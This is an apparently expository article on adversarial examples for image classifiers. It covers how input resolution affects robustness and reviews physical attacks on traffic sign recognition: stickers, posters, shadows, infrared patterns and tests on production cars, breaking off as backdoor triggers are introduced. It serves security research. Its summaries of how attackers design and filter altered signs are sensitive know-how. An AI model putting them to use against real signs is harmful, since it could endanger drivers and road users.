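A developer has to choose the size to which a classifier scales its images. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has an input dimension of 3,072, and one of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152. The larger image keeps more detail, but tests with random noise become less informative as the dimension grows. The changes that cause errors might also get smaller, and researchers have offered two possible reasons. One is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, which would affect every classifier. The other is the way neural networks add up their inputs, which better training might correct.

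### Comparing changes at different sizes

Brightening every colour value by 0.01 is equally faint in a small and a large picture. Its Euclidean norm is 0.55 at 32 × 32 pixels but 2.2 at 128 × 128, because the larger picture has 16 times as many values to add up. Researchers who want to compare pictures of different sizes therefore often use the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared changes:

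mean squared error = (Euclidean norm)² / n

where n is the input dimension. For the brightened pictures it is 0.0001 at either size.

If the smallest harmful change has a Euclidean norm of 1 at both sizes, its mean squared error is 16 times smaller in the large picture, and the typical change per value is a quarter as large. If the norm rose to 2 in the large picture, the classifier would be more robust there by the Euclidean measure but still less robust per pixel.

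### The geometric explanation

The geometric argument comes from an artificial problem in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. The "images" are random points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which sphere a point is on. A simple rule classifies every point correctly by comparing its distance from the centre with 1.15. Every point then has a margin of 0.15, in any number of dimensions.

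A trained network usually makes a few errors, though, and on a high-dimensional sphere almost every point is close to one of them. Suppose the network misclassifies 1 in 1,000 points on the inner sphere. In three dimensions, these errors could all be in one small patch, with half of the sphere more than 1.5 away. In 3,072 dimensions, at least half of the sphere is within about 0.06 of an error, wherever the errors are.

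This is an effect of *concentration of measure*, which means that nearly all points on a high-dimensional sphere lie close to any region that covers half of it. In three dimensions, 55% of the points on a sphere with radius 1 lie in a given half or within 0.1 of it. In 3,072 dimensions, all but about one in 70 million do. The shape of the region hardly matters, because no region of the same size has fewer points near it than a half-sphere.

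Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied the idea to images. An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Their argument has three steps:

1. A classifier divides the cube among its classes, and at most one class can get more than half. For any other class, the space outside its region covers at least half of the cube.
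2. By concentration of measure, the part of the region that is more than ε away from the outside fills at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. Only images in this part are safe from every change of size ε.
3. Let U be the peak density of the class, compared with an even spread over the cube. The chance that an image of the class falls into the safe part is at most U times the size of that part.

An image of the class is therefore misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

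1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The published theorem has exp(−2πε²). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noticed that the proof supports only the weaker form given here.)

If the images are spread evenly, U is 1, and at least 99.3% of them are misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The formula does not include the input dimension, so the bound is the same for small and large images. But a change of size 1 typically shifts each value by 0.018 at 32 × 32 pixels and by only 0.0045 at 128 × 128. Larger images are therefore easier to attack with faint changes, as long as U stays the same. The argument does not depend on how the classifier works. According to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), similar results hold for any division of a sphere, ball or cube into a few regions of substantial size.

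### Real images fill a tiny part of the space

Like the two-ball model, this result is hard to apply to photographs because they are not evenly spread. The images of one class are concentrated in a small part of the cube, so U is very large. Once U × exp(−πε²)/(2πε) exceeds 1, the formula's lower bound on the probability is negative and therefore uninformative.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed that robustness requires this crowding. If a classifier withstands changes of size ε, the safe images of a class must lie at least ε inside that class's region. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. Removing an outer layer 0.1 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than one part in 10^140 of its volume. A robust classifier can therefore exist only if most images of at least one class fit into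 a volume that shrinks exponentially with the input dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this property *localisation*, to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small volume. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if the classes are also well separated. In one of their examples, the images of the first class lie within 0.1 of a fixed point on a sphere, and their distances from that point are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class has no upper limit at the fixed point, so the geometric bound sets no limit on robustness. With a flat boundary along the edge of the first class, changes of size 0.01 can cause errors on only 10% of that class, however many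 dimensions the sphere has. The proof shows that robust classifiers exist for such data but gives no general method for finding one.

#### Measuring localisation

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether real image classes are localised. They used three collections: 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 AI-generated pictures in ten classes, one for each image generator. For each class they fitted a box around all the images, lined up with the directions in which the images vary most, and calculated

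λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

A typical side of the box then has length exp(−λ). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so a typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ also rose for the food and AI-generated pictures, to 2.27 and 2.70.

These values make the geometric bound useless for real images. For the seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, it gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 28, half the diagonal of the cube, but a search on small GTSRB images found harmful changes with average sizes below 2.

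The trend in λ may be somewhat exaggerated. A class of 300 seed photographs is far too small to fill a box in 27,648 dimensions, so the researchers expanded it to at least 30,000 images by rotating, cropping and filtering them. At 96 × 96 pixels, there are barely more images than dimensions, which tends to make the box's shortest sides look too short. But at 32 × 32 pixels, where there are about ten images per dimension, λ is already large enough to make the bound uninformative.

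The researchers could not measure how far apart the classes are, so localisation does not prove that a robust classifier exists for these pictures. Much of the localisation is also common to the whole collection. At the largest size, λ was 2.31 for all the seed photographs together, not far below the average of 2.91 for individual classes.

Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the spread of the data affects robustness more than the input dimension does. They compared MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs with the same number of classes. They enlarged the digits to 56 × 56 pixels so that the two sets had almost the same input dimension (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 photographs vary in many more ways than the digits do, so they fill more of the input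 space.

### The explanation from the network

Results on the two-spheres task suggest that robustness depends on the choice of classifier. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a robust method for this task that links any two points whose distance is below a threshold. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. A threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore links the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated, even if a point moves slightly. The chance of an exception falls exponentially as the dimension grows, so a larger input makes this method more reliable. However, Gilmer and colleagues found it extremely difficult to train standard networks to be robust on the same task in high dimensions.

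Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, looked for the cause in the networks. Their main idea needs only a single neuron that adds up n inputs:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Before training, a network's weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. This keeps the output on the same scale whatever n is. Larger weights would make the signal grow from layer to layer, and smaller ones would make it shrink.

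If an attacker may change each input by ε, the best strategy is to increase the inputs with positive weights and decrease those with negative ones. All n contributions then push the output in the same direction:

change in output ≈ n × ε × 1/√n = ε√n

Random changes of the same size ε mostly cancel out, so their sum is typically √n × ε × 1/√n = ε, which does not grow with the input size n.

The researchers call this *first-order* vulnerability because they assume that the output changes in proportion to the input. Going from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 pixels multiplies n by 16 and the attacker's effect by 4. Before training, the result also holds for ordinary multi-layer networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of how their layers are arranged.

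The square-root law applies when the change per pixel is fixed. The total Euclidean length of such a change grows as √n with the size of the picture. A step of fixed Euclidean length has the same effect on the neuron at any size, because the squared weights always add up to about 1.

#### The law after training

Training changes the weights, so the law might not hold afterward. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 256 × 256 pixels by copying each pixel. They trained separate networks for each size, with the same number of weights and with filters that covered the same part of the picture. The sum of the absolute values of the error measure's gradient still grew in proportion to √n, as the law predicts, and the networks with larger inputs were easier to attack. Accuracy was the same at all four sizes, so an accuracy test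 would not have revealed the difference in robustness.

As the researchers increased the strength of adversarial training, vulnerability rose less steeply with input size and eventually stopped depending on it. Accuracy barely changed at first but began to fall at about the strength that removed the dependence. For a given accuracy, the adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at every input size.

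Copied pixels contain no new information, so the researchers repeated the experiment with about 80,000 real photographs of 256 × 256 pixels in 12 classes, which they shrank to get the smaller sizes. Vulnerability again rose with image size. However, adversarial training gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the original photographs than on the shrunken ones. The extra detail therefore helped networks that had learned to use it robustly.

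On the training images, the gradients eventually stopped depending on the input size, but on test images they kept growing with √n. Training for longer added the last few points of test accuracy, even after the network's error measure on the test images had started to get worse, but it also made the network much easier to attack.

A network's design can make it slightly more robust. Most convolutional networks shrink the picture between layers by skipping positions, keeping the largest value in each small block, or averaging the block. In a test with 20 networks of each kind, those that averaged were more robust at nearly the same accuracy. Averaging spreads an attacker's change to one position over the whole block. It helped less than the theory predicted.

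#### The same accuracy, a different risk

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, worked out an exact formula for a simple case in which the true class depends on a weighted sum of the inputs and the classifier has learned slightly wrong weights. They counted only "consistent" attacks, which leave the true weighted sum unchanged. This excludes changes that really make one thing look more like another, such as painting a 3 into an 8.

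If the inputs follow a bell curve and have a typical total length of 1, the chance that a consistent attack of Euclidean size ε exists is

2Φ(ε × √(n(1 − m²))) − 1

where m is the correlation between the learned and the true weights, and Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed value is below z standard deviations. A classifier with m = 0.99 is right about 95.5% of the time in any number of dimensions. For ε = 0.1, a tenth of the length of the input, the formula gives 11% for 100 dimensions, 57% for 3,072 and 99.8% for 49,152. Only perfectly learned weights (m = 1) would rule out such attacks altogether.

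Real networks are not linear, and photographs are spread much less evenly than the bell curve assumption implies. But the weakness here comes from an error in the classifier, because with the correct weights there would be no consistent attack at any input size.

### More pixels need not do harm

Shafahi and colleagues also proved that enlarging a picture by copying its pixels does not make robust classification any harder. Suppose a classifier for 28 × 28 digits has a margin of 1. To classify a 56 × 56 version, we can average each 2 × 2 block of pixels and pass the result to the original classifier. Averaging at least halves the Euclidean norm of any change, so an attacker now needs a change of at least 2, which is twice the distance but the same mean squared error.

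Their experiments were consistent with this. With ordinary training, networks trained on enlarged digits were much easier to attack than networks trained on the originals. After adversarial training, the change needed to fool a network roughly doubled each time the image width and height doubled, from 28 × 28 pixels to 56 × 56 and then to 112 × 112.

Averaging also works for real photographs, provided that each pixel of the small version is the average of the block it replaces. A larger input therefore does not have to make a classifier less robust per pixel, because the developer can always average first. Doing so loses the accuracy that the finer detail would have added. If a network for large pictures is more fragile per pixel, either it handles the extra pixels badly or its extra accuracy relies on fine details that are easy to disturb.

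### A test on 192 networks

In their main experiment, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the seed, food and AI-generated pictures to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels, so that n ranged from 12,288 to 480,000 while the content stayed the same. For each collection and size, they trained four network designs in four ways, for a total of 192 networks. The four ways were normal training, adversarial training, and training with either JPEG compression or a denoising program, two filters meant to remove an attacker's changes.

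They attacked every network by following the gradient in small steps until its answer changed. They then recorded the mean squared error enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From the smallest input size to the largest, this error for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures. Adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 combinations of collection and size, but robustness still declined as the input size increased.

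The researchers conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the input grows. The table adds the Euclidean distance, calculated as √(n × mean squared error). "CLIP" here means the image part of the CLIP model with a small classifier on top.

| Pictures | Network | Mean squared error at 64 pixels (millionths) | At 400 pixels | Euclidean distance at 64 pixels | At 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
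| Seeds | CLIP, normal training | 1.74 | 0.173 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Food | ResNet50, normal training | 13.5 | 1.72 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Food | ResNet50, adversarial training | 316 | 56.8 | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| AI-generated | ResNet50, normal training | 6.93 | 0.053 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

In the first row, the mean squared error falls tenfold while the Euclidean distance roughly doubles. The network has become less robust by the first measure, which is per pixel, and more robust by the second.

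This row is weak evidence about input dimension, however, because CLIP resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels, so the network always receives 150,528 values. The original size still affects how much detail the picture contains and which patterns an attacker can create. In a 64-pixel picture that CLIP enlarges, an attacker can create only coarse patterns, whereas a 400-pixel picture also allows fine ones. The calculated distances also assume that the researchers measured the changes before the resizing. If they measured them afterwards, the distance would fall from 0.51 to 0.16.

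ResNet50, a convolutional network, does not have this complication, and its results depend on the kind of picture. The distance more than doubles for food pictures, as it does for CLIP on the seeds. It falls by almost half for AI-generated pictures, so the network becomes less robust on them by either measure.

The other published results for these two collections follow a similar pattern. For food, the distance rises when the input grows from 64 to 400 pixels for all 16 combinations of design and training. For AI-generated pictures, it rises for every version of CLIP and EfficientNet (another convolutional design) but falls or stays level for every version of ResNet50 and MobileNet. Recognising which program made a picture probably depends on faint traces in the fine detail, which would be easy to disturb.

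The square-root law predicts that when the input dimension grows by a factor of 39, the Euclidean distance stays the same and the mean squared error falls by the same factor. For food, the error fell by a factor of only 5 to 28, so the trained networks were more robust than the law predicts. For AI-generated pictures, the factor ranged from 6 to more than 300. The input dimension alone evidently does not determine how vulnerable a trained network is.

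#### Choosing the wrong answer

An attacker may want a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 80" for a stop sign. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much harder this is than causing any wrong answer. For the most robust seed networks, it took 3.8 times the mean squared error at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400 pixels, or about 2 and 1.5 times the distance. The mean squared error ratio also fell for food pictures, from 3.6 to 2.6, but not for AI-generated pictures, where it was 3.5 at the smallest size and 3.9 at the largest.

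They also proved that the extra distance becomes negligible in very high dimensions if every class has a fixed minimum share of the cube. If GTSRB's 43 classes had equal shares, the extra Euclidean distance would be at most about 1.1, however large the picture. But this proof also depends on a limit on the peak density U, so it has the same weakness as the original bound. The measurements are better evidence that a larger input gives little protection against a chosen error.

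### Which measure to use

The right measure depends on what disturbs the picture. For a change that should be too faint to notice, the change per pixel is the better guide, though only a rough one because people notice some patterns more easily than others. Change per pixel is also the better guide for a shadow or a sticker on a sign. It covers the same share of the sign at any resolution, so its Euclidean norm grows in proportion to the picture's side length in pixels.

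For a given amount of random camera grain per value, the chance that it pushes a picture across a flat boundary depends only on the Euclidean margin, whatever the input dimension. For ResNet50 on food, going from 64 to 400 pixels more than doubles the Euclidean distance, so the network should tolerate about twice as much grain. Yet an attacker needs only about a third as much change per value as at 64 pixels, so the larger network is less robust to attack even though it should be more robust to grain.

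Many of these changes are also too small to matter outside a computer. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. The change that makes CLIP misclassify the 400-pixel seed pictures averages about 0.0004 per value, a tenth of a step, so saving the altered picture would round most of it away. Someone who alters a printed sign has to make a change large enough for a camera to record, and the required size can't be determined from a mean squared error calculated on unrounded values.

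### What shrinking a traffic sign costs

None of these experiments used traffic signs. The signs in GTSRB's pictures range from 15 × 15 pixels (675 colour values) to 222 × 193 pixels (128,538 values), but each classifier scales them all to a single size. In the 2011 final, the winning committee's networks used 6,912 input values each and the multi-scale network used 1,024. By the square-root law, an equally faint attack would have about 2.6 times as much effect on one of the committee's networks as on the multi-scale network if both were untrained. The law can't be used to compare the trained networks.

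A developer could shrink the input to make such attacks harder, but the classifier would lose detail it needs. Stallkamp and colleagues sorted the competition results by sign size. Every program did worst on the smallest images, those up to 25 pixels across, and so did the people. The random forest and the linear baseline were affected most. The average human made no errors on signs larger than 75 pixels.

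Low resolution mainly destroys the digits on speed limit signs and the icons on danger signs. A smaller input could therefore cause more of the confusions that matter most on the road, such as reading 30 as 80.

The results by size are not a controlled test of resolution, because the small images show distant signs and the large ones show close signs with more motion blur. Some large images show the sign twice, slightly shifted. Large images are also rare, so a single misread sign can noticeably lower the accuracy for its size group.

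A controlled test would start with sharp pictures of signs at least 128 pixels across and shrink them to 64, 32 and 16 pixels by averaging. Researchers would then train the same network design at each size, with and without adversarial training, and record the accuracy, the dangerous confusions and the smallest harmful change by both measures. They should not enlarge small signs to fill the larger inputs, because a 15 × 15 sign scaled up to 128 × 128 pixels has about 73 times as many values but no more detail.

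## Altered signs and planted triggers

The searches in the last two sections altered image files. Someone at the roadside can change only the sign or the light that falls on it, and many changes that fool a classifier in a file are too faint to reproduce in print. Accurate classifiers might therefore be safer on the road than experiments with stored images suggest. Since 2017, researchers have tested this with stickers, posters, shadows and infrared light, on their own networks and on production cars.

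### What a change to a real sign has to survive

Unlike a change to a single stored image, a mark on a sign has to work in most of the frames that the camera records. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe several obstacles. The distance and angle change continuously as the car approaches, and the light may change too. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background, which changes with the viewpoint. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour that an algorithm might select for the mark.

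Some researchers thought these obstacles made such attacks impractical. As Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) recount in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Lu and colleagues showed in 2017 that two common object detectors still recognised altered stop signs. Later that year the same group fooled a detector, but needed large, obvious changes to do so.

Attackers usually overcome these obstacles by searching for a single change that causes errors on average across many versions of a picture, such as darker, smaller and tilted ones. The change has to push most of these versions across a decision boundary, so it generally has to be larger than the smallest change that would cause an error in any one of them. Most physical attacks are therefore visible, and people overlook them only if they look like something ordinary, such as graffiti or dirt.

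### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two networks that many later researchers have reused. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and classifies 17 types of sign from LISA, a dataset of US road signs, with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN uses the multi-scale design from the 2011 final and reached 95.7% accuracy on GTSRB. The researchers had no German stop sign to test, so they replaced the German stop signs in the dataset with US ones.

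Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. LISA-CNN classified all 15 photographs as "speed limit 45". With stickers designed for GTSRB-CNN, that model classified 12 of 15 photographs as "speed limit 80", two as "stop" and one as "keep right". The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), filming with a phone camera, and classified every tenth frame. The stickers caused the intended misclassification in 84.8% of these frames for LISA-CNN and 87.5% for GTSRB-CNN. A vote over several frames would therefore usually have produced the same error.

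The percentages measure how reliably one altered sign fooled each network, not how often an attacker's next sign would work. As with tracks, 15 photographs of one sign are closer to one trial than to 15. The researchers also knew every weight of the networks and cropped each picture by hand to match the images they had used to design the stickers. With partly random crops, LISA-CNN gave the intended answer in only 70% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in only 60%, but the networks were still wrong in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

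The LISA-CNN result has held up in a later test. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) reports that the same network, tested on newly photographed signs, classified every unaltered sign correctly and every stickered one incorrectly. It gave the attacker's intended label for 95.56% of the stickered signs.

### Choosing the signs that work

In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) replaced the hand-cropping with a program that found round signs in the video and passed them to a multi-scale network with an accuracy of 98.50% on GTSRB. They altered traffic signs, company logos and plain coloured discs so that the network would classify each as a particular traffic sign. They printed two posters of each kind, mounted them on a pole and drove towards them three times at about 16 km/h, starting 25 metres away.

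In frames where the program detected a sign, the altered traffic signs produced the intended answer 92.82% of the time, the logos 52.50% and the discs 96.51%. These rates are high partly because the researchers had picked posters that did well in simulated road conditions. Among all 440 altered traffic signs, 54.34% fooled the network as stored images, and 36.65% did so after random changes in brightness, size and viewing angle.

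Most of the changes did not fool a second network with a different design and an accuracy of 98.66%. When tested as stored images, only 7.14% of the altered traffic signs, 14.28% of the logos and 3.33% of the discs fooled it. But the best printed traffic sign fooled it in 96.68% of frames. An attacker who does not know which classifier a car uses would need only one sign that works, even though most would fail.

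Adversarial training reduced the success rate of attacks using altered traffic signs in stored images from 54.34% to 2.53%. It was less effective against attacks using logos, where the rate fell from 85.71% to 11.42%.

One of the attacks needs no weakness in the classifier. The researchers placed ridged plastic lenses over a print that combined two signs, so that the visible sign depended on the viewing angle. One such sign looked like "speed limit 60" from a height of 1.5 metres and "no passing" from 0.8 metres. The classifier read both views correctly. If a driver's eyes and a car's camera are at different enough heights, the driver can see one sign while the camera records another, and a more accurate classifier would not prevent this.

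#### A production car on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car electronics supplier Harman tested printed speed limit signs on a commercial system. They knew nothing about the car's classifier, so they designed the signs to fool their own GTSRB networks and hoped that some would also work on the car.

To avoid printing hundreds of failures, the researchers showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television and photographed them from different positions. They kept about 100 that fooled another network in more than 90% of the views where it read the original sign correctly. They chose a smaller set of these by hand and printed them at full size. The car then drove several laps past the signs at 30 to 70 km/h.

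About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. If none of the rejected candidates would have worked, the success rate among all 1,500 candidates would be below 3%. The 40% figure is the relevant one for a patient attacker, who can filter candidates in the same way, but it is far too high as an estimate of how vulnerable the car is to a randomly chosen altered sign.

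The 40% also depends on what the researchers counted as success. They included cases in which the sign recognition system froze for about a minute, but excluded those in which the car showed nothing. Ignoring a suspicious sign may be sensible, as they argue, but a car that ignores a real 30 sign could continue at 80.

### Shadows and infrared light

An attacker can make a network misclassify a sign without touching it, by casting a shadow on it. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) simulated this by darkening a triangular part of each sign and searching for the position most likely to cause an error. They tested LISA-CNN and a GTSRB-CNN with 99.00% accuracy on unaltered images, slightly above the average human score. In a sample of real photographs, shaded surfaces had on average 43% of the lightness of sunlit ones. Simulated shadows of that strength made GTSRB-CNN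 misclassify 90.47% of the test images, excluding pictures that were already dark. Much fainter shadows, which left 70% of the lightness, still caused errors on 66.73%.

A triangle has six coordinates, so searching for one involves far fewer possibilities than searching for changes to 3,072 separate colour values. A successful attack on GTSRB-CNN took 127 tries on average. The search needed the network's confidence values but not its weights.

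The researchers also used a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on a real US "speed limit 25" sign, and filmed the sign while moving closer. LISA-CNN misclassified all 220 frames, 95.91% of them as "speed limit 35". In indoor tests with a torch, it misclassified between 95% and 100% of the frames for each of four speed limit signs. As in the sticker experiment, somebody had marked the sign's outline by hand in every outdoor frame.

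Because the sun moves, the same object can cause an error at one time of day and be harmless at another. In one simulation, the network classified a German 30 sign correctly until 8:28:07 in the morning, then as "speed limit 80" for two minutes and "speed limit 20" for another 46 seconds. After that it classified the sign correctly again, so a test drive at nine o'clock would not have revealed the error.

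The 90% was measured with the worst shadow that a search could find for each image, so it is not an estimate of how often harmful shadows occur by accident. A tree or a lamp post could cast one, but ordinary shadows fall in arbitrary places, and most probably do less damage.

Training with randomly placed shadows reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 59% for LISA-CNN and from 90% to 74% for GTSRB-CNN. Clean accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point for both, so the protected and unprotected versions would be practically indistinguishable in an accuracy test.

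Infrared light is invisible to people, but some cameras record it. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes outdoor tests in which a vehicle approached altered signs from 30 metres away at 10 and 30 km/h. Headlights made no significant difference at distances of four to nine metres. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used near-infrared patterns that an attacker can change or switch on remotely. They tested two signs with 12 networks at distances of up to 20 metres and report high success rates. A driver who looks at such a sign can still read it correctly and override the car, but passers-by would not notice anything to report or remove.

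### Do the results apply to other networks?

Many of the attacks used the same few network designs, so the evidence is narrower than one might expect from the number of papers. Of the 19 attacks listed in the 2023 survey, at least nine used LISA-CNN, the multi-scale design behind GTSRB-CNN, or a network with spatial transformers like the one at the top of the GTSRB leaderboard. An attack that works on one of these might reveal a weakness of that network rather than of sign classifiers in general.

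Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*. They trained the three usual networks and five general-purpose ones on both LISA and GTSRB. The multi-scale network, one of the usual three, has 16.6 million weights, more than any of the general-purpose networks, while the other two have fewer than a million.

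Accuracy on clean GTSRB images ranged from 98.13% to 99.43% for the customary networks and from 96.06% to 99.18% for the general ones. The researchers then altered pictures of a stop sign and a 30 sign, both inconspicuously and in a clearly visible way. They conclude that the customary networks are significantly more susceptible to these changes. When they altered the US stop sign inconspicuously, the multi-scale and spatial transformer networks gave the intended wrong answer, "speed limit 45", with confidences of 80% and 89%. Three of the general networks gave the same wrong answer with confidences of 31% to 47%.

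Lower confidence is a limited form of robustness, since those three networks still misread a stop sign as a speed limit, but it would help if the car discarded uncertain answers. The researchers describe the other two, MobileNet and ShuffleNet, as resistant to both kinds of change. ShuffleNet had the lowest accuracy of all eight networks on GTSRB, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected it.

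The comparison used only two signs, so it cannot establish how much more robust general networks are. The networks trained on GTSRB also tended to misclassify the unaltered pictures, which makes their results harder to interpret.

Pavlitska and colleagues also printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. They tested only the standard networks this way. The table shows how often each network gave the intended wrong answer.

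| Network design | Clean accuracy on GTSRB | Trained on LISA: inconspicuous | Trained on LISA: visible | Trained on GTSRB: inconspicuous | Trained on GTSRB: visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 98.13% | 100% | 100% | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN (multi-scale) | 98.91% | 52.01% | 61.0% | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| Spatial transformer | 99.43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The training data mattered at least as much as the network's design. LISA-CNN gave the attacker's intended answer in every frame when trained on about 5,500 US images, but when trained on GTSRB it did so in fewer than 2% of frames for the inconspicuous change. The multi-scale network trained on GTSRB was far harder to fool in this study than in the 2017 experiment, where stickers worked in 87.5% of frames. The two studies used different methods to design the changes, so the earlier result may depend on its attack method.

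The spatial transformer network had the highest accuracy and the most extreme results. It never produced the intended answer for three of its four printed signs and always produced it for the fourth.

General-purpose networks can also misread signs with printed changes. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test of four such networks, two convolutional and two of the newer transformer type, on a real "speed limit 35" sign with two printed bars covering about 19% of it. Each network classified photographs taken from four distances. They were right in 6 of 16 cases, or in 12 after training with a new method intended to make them more robust. All the photographs show one sign from less than five metres away, so the test is evidence that such errors occur, but not of how common they are.

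### Commercial cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands that sell widely in the US. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits.

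The researchers recreated three published attacks that hide a sign, so that the car does not react to it. They designed each attack for two publicly available detectors and tested it on stop signs and 25 mph signs, for a total of 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car. They drove past each altered sign three times.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. The other two, both on the same car, hid the stop sign on all three runs. One used a later version of the sticker method by Eykholt and colleagues, and the other used a method from the 2019 paper *Seeing isn't Believing*. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar networks. The third attack had the highest success rate in those papers, at 89.8%, and had previously fooled a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars.

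With only three runs, three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% for that combination, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. The pattern across 28 combinations is stronger evidence, although the same few cars and signs recur in it. The two exceptions also matter, because the robustness of other models does not protect an owner of that one car model.

#### Why a memory makes hiding harder

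Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, covered it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. These systems store a detected sign with its position and clear it only after the car has passed.

To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose that the approach consists of m such moments and the attack works at each with an independent probability x. Then:

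chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)^m

An attack that hides a sign must work in every frame, while a false sign needs to be detected only once. If each attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each of five frames, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and a false sign appears 97% of the time. An average over frames would give 50% for both.

The researchers applied this reasoning to the three hiding attacks, against detectors that the attacker fully understood. They measured how often each printed attack hid a stop sign at different distances, then averaged the estimates over several driving speeds and detection times.

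| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a system with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Later version of the sticker method | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Third attack | 47.5% | 5.2% |

These estimates may be too low because results for different frames of the same sign are not independent, but the estimate for the sticker method does not depend much on independence. That attack hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car would almost certainly detect the sign before passing it.

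Memory also cannot explain all the results on real cars, because the only car that the attacks fooled had it, and the car without it resisted every attack. The slow driving probably also helped the cars resist the attacks. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, which gave each car up to 22 seconds to detect the sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph.

Memory makes the car more vulnerable to false signs. The false signs from *Seeing isn't Believing* had an estimated success rate of 87.6% on known detectors and 64.2% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for attacks that hide real signs. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars.

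Most of the earlier experiments tested whether a system would mistake one sign for another, but the study that reported 6.67% did not. For that kind of error, the effect of memory would depend on which reading the system keeps. If later readings replace earlier ones, the displayed speed limit comes from the last view before the car passes the sign. If the system keeps the first reading, the limit comes from the most distant view, when the sign is small and hardest to read. The 40% that Morgulis and colleagues measured does not contradict the 6.67%, because the two studies tested different kinds of error on different cars.

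A wrong reading may also not affect how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail did not change the behaviour of a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

### Planted triggers

Altered signs exploit weaknesses that training leaves by accident, but an attacker who can tamper with the training data can also create a weakness deliberately. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker adds a mark, called the *trigger*, to some training images and usually mislabels them. The network learns to classify ordinary signs correctly but to give the label the attacker chose when the trigger is present.

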